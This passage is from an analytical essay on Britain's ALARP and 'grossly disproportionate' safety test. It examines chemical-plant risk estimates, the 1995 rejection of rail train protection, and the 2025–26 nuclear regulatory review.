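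If the company compares the shutdown system with the alarm, the shutdown system now looks grossly disproportionate. It costs £50,000 more but adds only £1,857 of benefit, and ten times that is £18,570. HSE prevents this comparison by requiring companies to compare every option with the same starting point. The rule works less well if the company fitted the alarm last year, because the alarm is now part of the starting point. A company that improves safety in small, cheap steps may therefore never have to make a large improvement.

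Any formula is also limited to the measures that someone has thought of. ONR expects operators to start with the safest option and to record the alternatives they considered, including partial measures and combinations of measures.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A European project called ASSURANCE tested how much the results depend on who does the analysis. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from different countries analysed the same plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser works. They included HSE's major hazards unit, consultants, research institutes and a university. All the teams received the same documents, could join a site visit and shared the answers to one another's questions. Each identified the hazards and estimated the risks with its own methods. Six teams calculated probabilities, while the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail.

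In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report that different teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by a factor of up to about 10,000. One team estimated that a 10-inch pipe would rupture once in 2,500 years, and another once in 50 million. This was partly because the teams assumed different pipe lengths, from 10 metres to 900, and different hours of use per year. They also took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database.

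The organisers then set fixed values for the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after this change.

| Accident | Own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the connection between a ship and its unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
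| Failure of the connection between a truck and its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the differences shrank to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. But their own figures show that the disagreement about the truck's tank became about 20 times wider, and that the estimates for the ship's unloading arm still differed by a factor of about 600.

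One team divided the accident at the truck unloading arm into four causes, including a truck moving unexpectedly and a badly connected flange. It had general failure data for only one of them. It had to guess how likely the other three were, and those guesses affected the result more than the data did.

The teams also disagreed about what an accident would do. They calculated how far from a burst pressurised tank the ammonia would still be strong enough to kill 1 per cent of people, and their answers ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, they disagreed on what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some treated it as if the tank vanished and released everything at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

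For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. Without the most pessimistic team, the range was still 20 to 200. HSE's imaginary explosion has the same frequency and kills 20 people. If it killed 2,000, and injured proportionately more, the company's limit would rise from £93,000 to £9.3 million.

The exercise probably exaggerated some of the differences. A real operator knows how long its pipes are, while the teams had little contact with the plant's staff. The organisers had also invented a denser population around the site to bring out disagreements. But a real operator usually commissions only one analysis, so nobody sees how much a second team's results would have differed. The first team's own margin of error may not reveal the problem either. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise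 on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the differences between teams.

Another European benchmark also used a single ammonia installation. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the consultancy Technica planned to analyse the installation twice with the same software, once quickly with the default settings and once with more carefully prepared data. Comparing the results would show how much they depended on the analyst's effort.

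The six ASSURANCE teams that calculated probabilities did agree closely about which accidents were most and least likely. Their agreement supports using risk analysis to decide which danger to tackle first, but it gives much less support to a decision that depends on whether a measure costs nine or eleven times its benefit.

### Alternatives to the disproportion factor

Even with perfect estimates, economists would object to k, because it can require a company to pay several times what a measure is worth. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to reconcile the principle with ordinary cost-benefit analysis by asking what the principle can reasonably require.

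The two approaches can agree if k represents something that B leaves out. The people living beside a chemical plant bear its danger while others take most of the profit, so society may want to give their safety extra weight. The accident estimate may also be too low. An analyst who included both concerns in B could set k at 1 and might still recommend the same measure. But the analyst would have to state how much each concern was worth, which a general factor of 3 or 10 does not show.

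k is hard to defend if it does not represent anything of this kind. With a factor of 10 and the 2024 British value, a company could have to spend almost £25 million for each death it expects to prevent. The same money might prevent more deaths elsewhere. But ORR says the law does not let a dutyholder offset one risk against another, so the company could not defend itself by pointing to lives it saved at another site.

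The J-value, or judgement value, is a rival method that the engineer Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2006. It estimates how much a measure would lengthen people's lives and the most income they could reasonably give up for that gain, rather than starting with a fixed value for preventing a death. J is the actual cost divided by this maximum reasonable cost, so a result above 1 means the measure costs too much. Saving a young person generally justifies more spending than saving an old one, because the young person has more years to gain. PolicyBristol (2018) describes the result as "an objective balance" between spending and life expectancy.

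HSE's nuclear division commissioned a review of the J-value method from Michael Spackman, an economist. The review, NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), treats J as a ratio of cost to benefit in which the value of preventing a death changes from one calculation to the next without anyone stating it. In *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"* (2011), Thomas and Jones maintained that the method gives "objective advice". In a letter to the regulator, Thomas called the review "one-sided" and said it contained major flaws.

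The J-value method applies one rule consistently, unlike the operators ORR interviewed. But someone still has to judge that remaining years of life should determine how much protection a person gets, and estimate how quickly extra income loses its value as people become richer. The method also needs an accident probability as an input, so it would not have settled the disagreement about the truck's unloading arm.

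ONR treats gross disproportion as mainly a question of reasoned argument about what more the operator could do and why it should not do it, and does not expect a calculation to decide the matter. A calculation helps because it sets out assumptions that other people can challenge. An inspector can ask why the company assumed 10 metres of pipe, where it found the failure rate and why it chose a factor of 3. HSE requires its inspectors to judge gross disproportion as a team. Where serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure, HSE tells them to take a precautionary approach.

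The train operator LNER gave ORR an example of such a challenge. After a collision at Salisbury, LNER considered ways to improve the equipment that drops sand on the rails to help trains grip. It found the cost of two options grossly disproportionate and the cost of a third potentially so. LNER said it would test the third option's figures further, and it had specialist advisers review the decision.

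This defence of judgement depends on somebody checking the judgements. ORR does not routinely examine operators' decisions about what is reasonably practicable. It relies mainly on safety data, inspections, audits and investigations, so outsiders may not challenge some calculations until after an accident.

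## British railways: the train protection system judged too expensive

In March 1995 the British government decided not to fit automatic train protection (ATP) across the national rail network, because it would cost far more than its safety benefits were worth. Over the next five years, 38 people died in two crashes, at Southall and Ladbroke Grove, that working ATP would have prevented.

### What ATP does at a red signal

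A signal passed at danger (SPAD) occurs when a train runs past a red signal. Drivers never do this on purpose, and it rarely leads to a crash. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems* reports 596 SPADs in 1999/2000, but fewer than one fatal accident from SPADs every two years.

Between the 1950s and the 1980s British Rail, the state-owned operator, installed an automatic warning system. It sounds an alarm in the cab as the train approaches a red signal, and applies the brakes if the driver does not cancel the alarm. If the driver cancels it and then fails to brake, the system does not stop the train.

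Automatic train protection (ATP) slows a train for a red signal whether or not the driver reacts. Equipment beside the track sends information about the signals and speed limits ahead to a computer on the train, which continuously checks the train's speed and applies the brakes if it is too high. The system is expensive because both the trains and the track need new equipment.

### From Clapham to the 1995 decision

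A collision near Clapham Junction in London in December 1988 made ATP a political issue. The Transport Secretary told Parliament that 35 people had died (Hansard, 1989). ATP could not have prevented the crash, because it relies on the signals being right, and faulty wiring had made a signal show green when it should have been red.

Hidden's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), also looked at wider rail safety. According to Riddington, Beck and Cowie's *Evaluating train protection systems* (2004), it recommended that British Rail introduce ATP on a large part of its network within five years, giving priority to busy lines. British Rail already intended to install ATP across its whole network and set up trials on the Great Western and Chiltern lines. By 1994 the trials had shown that ATP worked but was poor value for money.

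Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, puts the cost at £482 million over 20 years. The safety benefits were worth £57 million, of which £25 million came from preventing deaths and injuries and £32 million from avoiding damage and disruption. Subtracting the avoided damage and disruption from the cost, as is normal under HSE's checklist, leaves £450 million to prevent casualties valued at £25 million. That is 18 times the benefit, or about £14 million for each death prevented, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. The official value of preventing a fatality was £784,000. StrategicRisk, a trade magazine, later put the cost that the government had rejected at £11 million per life.

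ATP clearly failed the test at a disproportion factor of 2 or 3. At a factor of 10, the result depended on how avoided damage was counted. If it counts as a safety benefit instead of a saving, the cost was 8.5 times the benefit, and the railway would have had to install the system. The ratio also depended on the value placed on a life. HSE later used £2.65 million per death when it assessed a cheaper system, according to Hansard (2002). At roughly that value, ATP would have cost about five times its benefit.

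Brian Mawhinney, the Transport Secretary, gave his reasons in a written answer in Hansard (1995). The accidents that ATP would prevent caused about 3 per cent of rail deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. British Rail and Railtrack, the company that had taken over the track and signals, advised him that the costs of fitting ATP across the whole network far outweighed the benefits. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, agreed and said that other safety spending would probably save more lives.

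British Rail had many other safety projects to consider. *The Toss of a Coin*, an insider's memoir on ABCtales, puts the cost of its proposed schemes at anywhere from about £64,000 per life saved to "almost infinity". Together they would have cost more than £300 million a year, and the government had set aside £200 million. These figures give a minister a good reason to spend public money elsewhere, but the reason is weaker under ALARP, which does not let a dutyholder offset one risk against another.

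Mawhinney rejected ATP only for the network as a whole. He kept the two trials running, wanted ATP on new high-speed lines, and said that it or something similar might be justified on parts of the existing network. HSE and Railtrack were to work out which parts.

Railtrack took a narrow view of its duty. Riddington and colleagues report that its director of safety told the chief railway inspector in 1995 that Railtrack had no legal basis for providing ATP if it was not reasonably practicable. ALARP sets a minimum, and companies may do more. But privatisation had divided the track and the trains between different companies, and Dyer explains that Railtrack could not impose safety requirements on the others unless they were reasonably practicable. For any measure that needed equipment on both track and trains, the legal minimum was therefore, in effect, the most that Railtrack could require.

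### The cheaper substitute

The railway developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) instead. It uses two pairs of radio loops laid on the track. The first pair lies some distance before the signal and works as a speed trap. One loop starts a timer on the train, and if the signal is red and the train reaches the other loop before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. The second pair is at the signal and stops any train that passes it at red, whatever its speed.

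Unlike ATP, TPWS checks the train only at these points. The basic version could stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the standard 200 yards beyond the signal, if its brakes were good enough. About a third of the network's mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph. The equipment could also fail without the driver knowing.

Railtrack estimated in 1999 that TPWS would prevent about 65 per cent of SPAD accidents for about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP. By 2002 the industry estimated that TPWS would remove more than 80 per cent of the risk that ATP would have removed, according to Hansard (2002). The saving became much less certain as TPWS grew more complicated during development, and by 2001 its estimated cost had passed £450 million, close to the 1994 estimate for ATP. Evans thinks the ATP estimate was itself too low.

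Evans compares both systems with positive train control, the American equivalent of ATP:

| | ATP, Britain | TPWS, Britain | Positive train control, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
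| Safety benefit for each £1 or $1 spent | 12p | 18p | 5 cents |
| Did the government require it nationally? | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison is biased towards TPWS because Evans discounted the ATP figures at 8 per cent a year but did not discount those for TPWS. Discounting at that rate roughly halves the value of a steady benefit over 20 years. If most of the cost of TPWS came at the start, it was no better value than ATP.

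TPWS went ahead because the government stopped relying on the ALARP test. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else, so no company could argue that TPWS cost too much. Evans says that Parliament "sidestepped" the question.

The United States reached the same result in a similar way. Regulators had long rejected positive train control (PTC) as poor value. After a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008, Congress ordered railroads to install the system by the end of 2015. The Federal Railroad Administration, which had to write the rules, said that Congress had in effect "set its own value on PTC".

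### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

At Southall, in west London, a high-speed passenger train passed a red signal in September 1997 and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The passenger train belonged to Great Western, which ran one of the two ATP trials. The train was fitted with ATP, but it was not in use. The ordinary warning system was also switched off, because nobody had repaired a fault that staff had already reported. Great Western was having almost ten faults of that kind a week.

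ATP, unlike TPWS, would have prevented the Southall crash. But the crash is poor evidence that the 1995 cost calculation was wrong, because this railway had already bought ATP. It lacked maintenance and the will to make the trial work. The government's decision may have weakened that will, since Great Western came close to abandoning the trial.

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided head-on with an express. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 500, according to Wilson's *Taking control*. Thames Trains, which ran the commuter train, had commissioned a cost-benefit study of automatic train protection (ATP) the year before. Studies of the line had concluded that ATP was not worth the money.

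ATP would have prevented this crash too, but so would TPWS. Ministers had signed the regulations requiring TPWS only that summer. The railway had conceived TPWS in 1995 as a quick replacement for ATP, but the project slowed during privatisation and trials did not begin until 1998.

The BBC's *Crash survivors attack Railtrack* reports that survivors of both crashes accused Railtrack of putting costs before safety. The Independent pointed out that, 11 years after the Clapham crash, the railway had still not carried out recommendation 46 of Hidden's report, which called for ATP.

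Evans explains that this reaction is so powerful because leaving out a device that would remove a known risk means accepting preventable deaths. The argument is strongest when the victims are passengers who did nothing wrong. But it takes no account of the size of the risk or the cost of the device, so it would justify almost any safety measure.

### What the joint inquiry concluded

John Uff and Lord Cullen, who led the inquiries into the two crashes, published a joint report on train protection in March 2001. They advised against any significant extension of British Rail's ATP, which newer technology had overtaken, and did not call for the government to reverse its 1995 decision. They supported TPWS as a stopgap, despite considerable doubts about how well it would work, and expected it to cut the likelihood of deaths from SPADs by about two-thirds.

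For the longer term they favoured the European Train Control System (ETCS), a modern form of ATP. They wanted regulations requiring it to protect every train running above 100 mph by 2010, because they did not trust a fragmented industry to install it voluntarily.

Uff and Cullen held that cost-benefit analysis should be only one factor in such decisions. They accepted that any future ATP would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis could support, but found a general consensus in favour of it. They had not been asked to judge whether the new systems passed a cost-benefit test, and did not try to. They left governments to decide whether to spend so much public money on train protection instead of on other rail or road safety measures.

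The consensus ended in 2002, when an industry team calculated that the inquiry's timetable would cost £75 million for each life saved. The team also argued that the disruption would push passengers onto the roads, where more of them would die. The government accepted its case for a slower programme. In HSE's review, *Train Protection*, economists agreed that the timetable was inappropriate but found that the team had seriously overstated or understated important quantities. Evans and a colleague later modelled a similar safety measure and found that the switch to road travel would have little effect on total deaths.

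The £75 million figure was so high partly because TPWS was already being installed. The benefit of ETCS was therefore limited to preventing the accidents that TPWS would miss. The alarm at the chemical plant similarly reduced the benefit of adding a shutdown system.

### Was the 1995 judgement wrong?

Riddington and colleagues say that the 1995 analysis excluded the cost of catastrophes altogether. British Rail reported that no accident that ATP could have prevented had killed more than seven people. It admitted that one could easily kill ten times as many, but found "no ready way" to put a number on that possibility.

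They tried to fill the gap for the line between Paddington and Didcot, where both crashes happened. Their computer model simulated 25 years of accidents 1,000 times. It drew the number and severity of each year's accidents at random, based on past records, so a few runs included a disaster. Under their most likely assumptions, the benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in 48 per cent of the runs. The average result was a gain of £10.8 million, because the large benefits of preventing rare disasters outweighed the small losses in many other runs.

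ATP produced that gain only when the researchers used higher values for safety and lower discount rates. When they valued a life at £1 million and discounted at 8 per cent, ATP lost £6.4 million on average, even though every version of the model included disasters. The researchers also chose this line after two trains had crashed on it.

Their results still weaken the railway's case, because ALARP can require a measure that costs more than its benefit. With a life valued at £2.5 million and the discount rate still at 8 per cent, the average loss was £2.25 million. The other figures for that version imply that ATP cost less than one and a half times its benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion. The railway may therefore have been wrong about this line, even if it was right about the whole network.

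The crashes are weaker evidence. The 1994 figures imply that, without ATP, preventable accidents would cause the equivalent of about three deaths a year, or roughly 15 between the decision and Ladbroke Grove. The actual number was at least 39, including one in a 1996 collision at Watford, on a line without ATP. A few rare accidents can easily produce a total that far from the average. Even if the estimate was three times too low, ATP would still have cost about six times its benefit, which is too much if the limit is a factor of 3 but not if it is 10.

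When ministers rejected ATP, they accepted that some people would die in accidents it could have stopped, so those deaths do not by themselves prove the decision wrong. The delay in introducing a cheaper system is harder to defend. Ministers had rejected ATP partly on the understanding that one would follow, but four and a half years later it was not protecting the signal at Ladbroke Grove.

Later experience supports the substitute, TPWS. Evans found that between 2003, when TPWS installation finished, and early 2012, there were no fatal accidents that ATP could have prevented. If such accidents had continued at two every five years, the chance of eight years without one would have been about 4 per cent. If TPWS prevented two-thirds of them, the chance rises to about one in three. Part of the improvement probably had other causes, because the rate of fatal train collisions and derailments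 had been falling by about 5.5 per cent a year since 1967.

By 2009 ATP covered 4 per cent of track in the UK, compared with 47 per cent in France, 90 per cent in Germany and 99 per cent in the Netherlands. Evans suspects that the other countries' governments, like Congress, were willing to pay more than a cost-benefit analysis would support.

Evans also thinks that British law requires too much. When Asquith wrote of gross disproportion in 1949, no official value of preventing a death existed. Joseph Edwards's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. The official value in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. Evans argues that the court wanted a wide margin because compensation was so low, and that a modern value makes the margin unnecessary. His account of the court's motive is a guess. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have used different words in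 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

### How the railway decides now

Rail companies now follow Taking Safe Decisions, a framework from RSSB, the industry's safety body. The framework's cost-benefit tool uses the value of preventing a fatality, according to RSSB's *Safety Risk Management*. Gilmartin writes in *Is there a balance between safety and costs* that a company will find it extremely hard to justify making safety worse to save money. Removing an existing protection is therefore much harder to defend than never having installed it.

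Rail deaths no longer receive a higher value than road deaths. Researchers surveyed the public after Ladbroke Grove and found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally. Three British studies also found no reason to value a death more highly because it happened in a large accident. However, ORR applies a higher disproportion factor to such accidents, which can restore the extra weight that the research did not support.

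TPWS now covers about 40 per cent of the main line network, mostly at high-risk places such as junctions, and has cut the risk from SPADs, speeding and buffer collisions by 60 per cent, according to Railway Gazette. ETCS is spreading slowly as the railway renews its signals. Evans concludes that the case for full protection now rests almost entirely on other benefits, such as running more trains on the same track, because TPWS has already removed much of the danger.

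## British nuclear power: the complaint that the test demands too much

After the rail crashes, survivors complained that the railway had put cost before safety. In nuclear power, the loudest complaint is that ALARP makes developers pay for precautions that protect almost nobody.

Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, makes the fullest case that the test demands too much. He is an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, and the government appointed him in 2025 to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. He calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames regulation for much, but not all, of the decline.

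### Turning a risk of death into a radiation dose

ONR compares a plant's safety case with nine sets of numbers. Each set has an upper and a lower level, which correspond to the two boundaries in the tolerability framework. ONR expects every new plant to meet the upper level, the "basic safety level", and may shut down an old plant that does not. The lower level is called the "basic safety objective" in the principles that ONR is now revising. When a plant's figures are below that level, ONR considers further study of the safety case a poor use of its inspectors' time.

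Some of these levels are radiation doses, so the regulator had to convert a chance of dying into a dose. The unit of dose is the sievert, and a thousandth of it is a millisievert (mSv). Radiation protection bodies generally assume that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Under this "linear no-threshold" model, each sievert adds about 5 per cent to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The framework treats a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable, so the matching dose is

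0.000001 a year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, a year

ONR's objective for anyone outside the site during normal operation is a dose of 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical treatment. In Cornwall, where radon gas seeps from the ground, the average is 8.3 mSv. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective.

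Fingleton concludes that 0.02 mSv is far too cautious. The comparison with everyday doses shows that the risk is small, but whether it is worth reducing also depends on the cost of reducing it. He also points out that Canadian and Japanese operators plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. Those figures are "dose constraints", which cap the planned dose while the operator keeps looking for ways to lower it further, whereas the British objective is the level at which the regulator stops pressing for reductions. Britain also recommends a constraint of 0.3 mSv for a single source, so the countries differ less than his comparison suggests.

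The one-in-a-million calculation does not explain the figures for workers. The objective for employees who work with radiation is 1 mSv a year. Under the same model, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, fifty times the framework's "broadly acceptable" level. The regulator therefore used something besides that level to set the workers' figure.

### How standards ratchet upwards

When HSE's nuclear inspectorate (later ONR) updated the principles in 2006, it lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that the reductions "were not prompted by reviews of risk estimates". This is Fingleton's best evidence that ALARP can work as a ratchet, tightening whenever the industry improves and never loosening.

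He describes a similar process for equipment. A new plant includes an extra control, perhaps because it was easy to add to that design. Designers and inspectors start to regard it as relevant good practice, so the next plant must have it too, even if it is expensive there, and its designers may add another. Requirements grow even though the danger has not increased, and nobody compares the cost at the new plant with the benefit.

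Some of this is how ALARP should work. When a safety measure becomes cheaper, a cost that was once grossly disproportionate to the benefit can become reasonably practicable, and the law then requires the measure. Falling doses may reflect this. The ratchet becomes a fault when past performance replaces the comparison of cost and benefit. The low average doses in 2006 were achieved at existing plants and don't show what a further reduction would cost at a new one.

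Good practice is supposed to save effort, because a company that follows it need not weigh every precaution from scratch. Fingleton argues that the nuclear industry has turned it into a list of fixed requirements. ONR writes its principles and technical guides for inspectors, but designers commonly read them as a specification. Some take RGP to mean "regulatory good practice" rather than "relevant good practice". Companies without enough in-house experts rely on the guidance because it looks like the smoothest route to approval. They expect that arguing for an alternative will take more work than adding the control, and some newcomers to Britain fear that arguing will damage their reputation with the regulator. Much of the industry also faces little competition, so it has little reason to save money.

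### Two disputes about one reactor

Both of Fingleton's reactor examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Its designer, Hitachi-GE, submitted it for Generic Design Assessment, in which British regulators examine a reactor design before anyone builds it at a particular site. The assessment ran from 2013 to 2017.

The design put the spent fuel pool on the reactor building's operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. Hitachi-GE argued, from experience in other countries, that this arrangement was already ALARP. Some ONR inspectors disagreed. They cited a rule at Sizewell B that limits lifts to 30 centimetres, and treated it as relevant good practice even though Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives discussed included duplicate lifting systems, a major redesign of the building, and a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. According to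 Fingleton, these were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

If his account is right, the legal test eventually gave the correct answer, and the waste came from starting with another plant's rule and making the designer prove it was irrelevant.

The other dispute concerns high-efficiency filters that Hitachi-GE added to the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton writes that this expensive change cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, or 0.0001 mSv a year for the public. An earlier online article said the filters cut exposure *to* 0.0001 mSv, about the dose from eating a banana. A cut *to* that level could have removed a much larger dose.

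On Fingleton's account, the filters would have cut a neighbour's radiation dose by 0.0001 mSv a year, which lowers that person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million. If 100,000 neighbours each gained that much for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.03 deaths. That benefit is worth about £74,000 at the 2024 British value, or £148,000 if deaths from cancer count double, as in HSE's checklist. Even with a disproportion factor of 10 applied to the higher figure, Hitachi-GE could have refused to spend more than about £1.5 million. Fingleton does not give the price of the filters, so a reader cannot tell how badly they failed the test.

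ONR denies that it demanded the filters. Its reply to the online article, *Our assessment was not bananas* (2025), says that Hitachi-GE and its British consultants reviewed the ventilation system themselves and "unilaterally concluded" that the filters were appropriate. They made the decision early in the assessment, so it did not cause the four and a half years that the article complained about.

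The final review, published four months later, does not contradict this. Fingleton uses the filters as an example of companies adding controls to satisfy the regulator instead of defending their existing design. A more lenient legal test might not have stopped Hitachi-GE from adding them, because ONR says no inspector had applied the existing test. The remaining complaint is that ONR did not tell the company it was going too far. Fingleton thinks regulators should do so, since the government's code for regulators includes helping businesses avoid unnecessary burdens.

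ONR accepts part of this criticism. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) acknowledges on ONR's behalf that operators seldom challenge its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so. A business school that ONR hired to study its culture praised its expertise and independence but found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. ONR has since helped the government write guidance on applying ALARP. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* includes a principle on how to get clarification or a second opinion.

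Nuclear operators can save money and time under the existing law by challenging the regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by pressing for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

### Assessments that leave out the cost

Nuclear operators estimate the benefits of safety measures carefully, using probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. They rarely estimate the costs as carefully. Fingleton finds that a large majority of operators' ALARP assessments rely on qualitative argument. Without a cost estimate, an operator will struggle to show that a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

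He wants operators to use cost-benefit analysis more often and regulators to be ready to act on the results, including the cost of delay. The ammonia plant exercise supports ONR's reluctance to settle questions about accidents by calculation. Calculation is better suited to routine emissions, because an operator can estimate them from similar plants and ask a supplier for the price of a filter. The main uncertainty is whether very small doses do any harm, and the analyst can show the result with and without that harm.

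The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose system most countries follow, warns against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by large populations. The filter calculation above does this, so £1.5 million is better read as a generous upper limit than as an estimate.

### What Fingleton would change

Recommendation 6 would make the government, instead of ONR, responsible for defining tolerable nuclear risk. Fingleton regards the definition as a political judgement about how much risk society should accept in return for nuclear power. One of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C should produce about 12 terawatt hours of electricity a year, and generating the same amount from gas would release 4.8 million tonnes of carbon. A regulator cannot take those avoided emissions into account when deciding whether to require a filter, but ministers can when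 they set the overall policy.

Ministers would also direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless it had "strong and compelling reasons" not to. At present the duty to reduce risk applies however small the risk is. Fingleton considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that ONR could override.

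Under recommendation 7, regulators would review their numerical targets and rewrite their guidance to make clear that it is not a set of requirements. Operators would identify the relevant good practice themselves and could draw on practice in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and oil and gas.

Recommendation 8 would replace the legal test of whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate with a test of whether the measure is proportionate. The answer would depend on the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. The last factor would let an operator argue that a precaution threatened the power station itself.

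The legal reasons for this recommendation are weak. Fingleton relies on Lord Mance's "unjustified gloss" remark in *Baker v Quantum*, but that remark does not bind other courts. He also writes that other countries do not use gross disproportion, but Australia's model safety law includes it.

His examples do not support the change very well either. He reports that the industry applies a disproportion factor of about 10 at the basic safety level and 1 at the basic safety objective. Removing "grossly" would therefore make little difference to plants that are already very safe. It would matter most near the basic safety level, where a measure costing five times its benefit is compulsory today and might become optional. Plants near that level are likely to be old and built to earlier standards. The disputes over the filters and the lift limit are arguments for better guidance and bolder operators,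 and so for recommendation 7.

### The critics' objections

Campaign groups that regularly meet ONR objected to the taskforce's interim report. The ONR-NGO Forum's *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce* (2025), a submission on Stop Sizewell C's website, warns that "more proportionate" may be a euphemism for "more lenient". The groups blame delays on the complexity of reactors, poor project management, politicians' unrealistic promises and a shortage of capacity in the industry.

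They also cite ONR's own 2024 survey, in which 72 per cent of participating stakeholders thought that ONR acted proportionately and 9 per cent disagreed. At sites where companies were building new reactors, 75 per cent agreed and nobody disagreed. These answers count against the claim that inspectors routinely make unreasonable demands, but less strongly against Fingleton's argument that companies have grown used to excessive precautions and have little reason to object.

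The groups' complaint about evidence is harder to answer. They asked the taskforce to publish the material behind its conclusions, with names removed where necessary. The final review still gives no references for its case studies, because Fingleton wanted people to speak openly. The cost of the filters and the length of the argument about the lift limit therefore remain unknown.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex make the same criticism in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They write that the review merely asserts that current interpretations of nuclear risk are too cautious. They argue that ALARP developed over decades because nuclear accidents can be severe and long-lasting, and that events have often confirmed risks that the industry had at first denied. They also object that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power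 as given and never compared it with the alternatives.

That last objection weakens the argument about carbon. A reactor saves 4.8 million tonnes a year only if gas would otherwise supply the electricity. If wind farms would supply it instead, the reactor saves much less, and the case for accepting more risk to build it is weaker.

Their warning about severe accidents does not address the complaint about routine doses. A plant can release almost no radiation in normal operation and still have a small chance of a disaster, and ONR sets separate levels for each. Someone could reasonably want to relax the levels for routine doses and keep those for accidents, but Recommendation 8 would change the test for both.

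### The government's response

Ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and published their plans on 13 March 2026. They promised in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to carry out the whole programme by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time.

Ministers planned to appoint an independent expert panel to examine how the nuclear industry uses the tolerability framework. The panel would compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and of British regulators in other fields, including medicine. It would also consider whether ONR should derive dose levels from the framework at all, and whether ministers should issue the direction that Fingleton wanted. Ministers asked for its findings by June 2026. They ruled out changes to the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework, so the panel could question how ONR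 uses the one-in-a-million figure but could not change the figure.

Ministers agreed that 0.02 mSv was too low, and said it leads regulators to impose upgrades "where there are no health benefits". That claim contradicts their decision to keep the linear no-threshold model, under which every reduction in dose brings some benefit. They could consistently have said that the benefit was too small to justify the cost.

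The UK government promised less on the legal test than Fingleton had asked for. He wanted to abolish "grossly disproportionate", but the government undertook to define it through regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act, which gives a general power to make health and safety regulations. Elsewhere in the same document, ministers describe the task as clarifying "the legal definition of proportionality" and say they will have regard to his proposals, which leaves open whether the phrase will be defined or abolished. They planned to consult industry and trade unions in summer 2026 and to settle the changes before the end of the year.

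The regulations will need careful drafting, because the response states the existing test backwards. It describes the test as whether the benefit of a measure is grossly disproportionate to its cost, rather than the reverse. Ministers promised that the regulations would not reduce the protection of workers or the public. If the new definition lets an operator leave out a measure that the law now requires, somebody will be less well protected. The promise is easiest to keep if the regulations only stop companies from doing more than the law already requires.

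The UK government also intends to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work. The ordinary ALARP comparison leaves out such wider benefits, so this proposal could matter as much as the definition.

### From "objective" to "focus level"

The draft of ONR's new *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), published on 27 July, renames the basic safety objective as the "regulatory focus level" and the "numerical targets" as "risk indicators". Below the focus level, inspectors should check that the operator's estimate of the risk is credible but should not seek further improvements. The draft states that the levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives".

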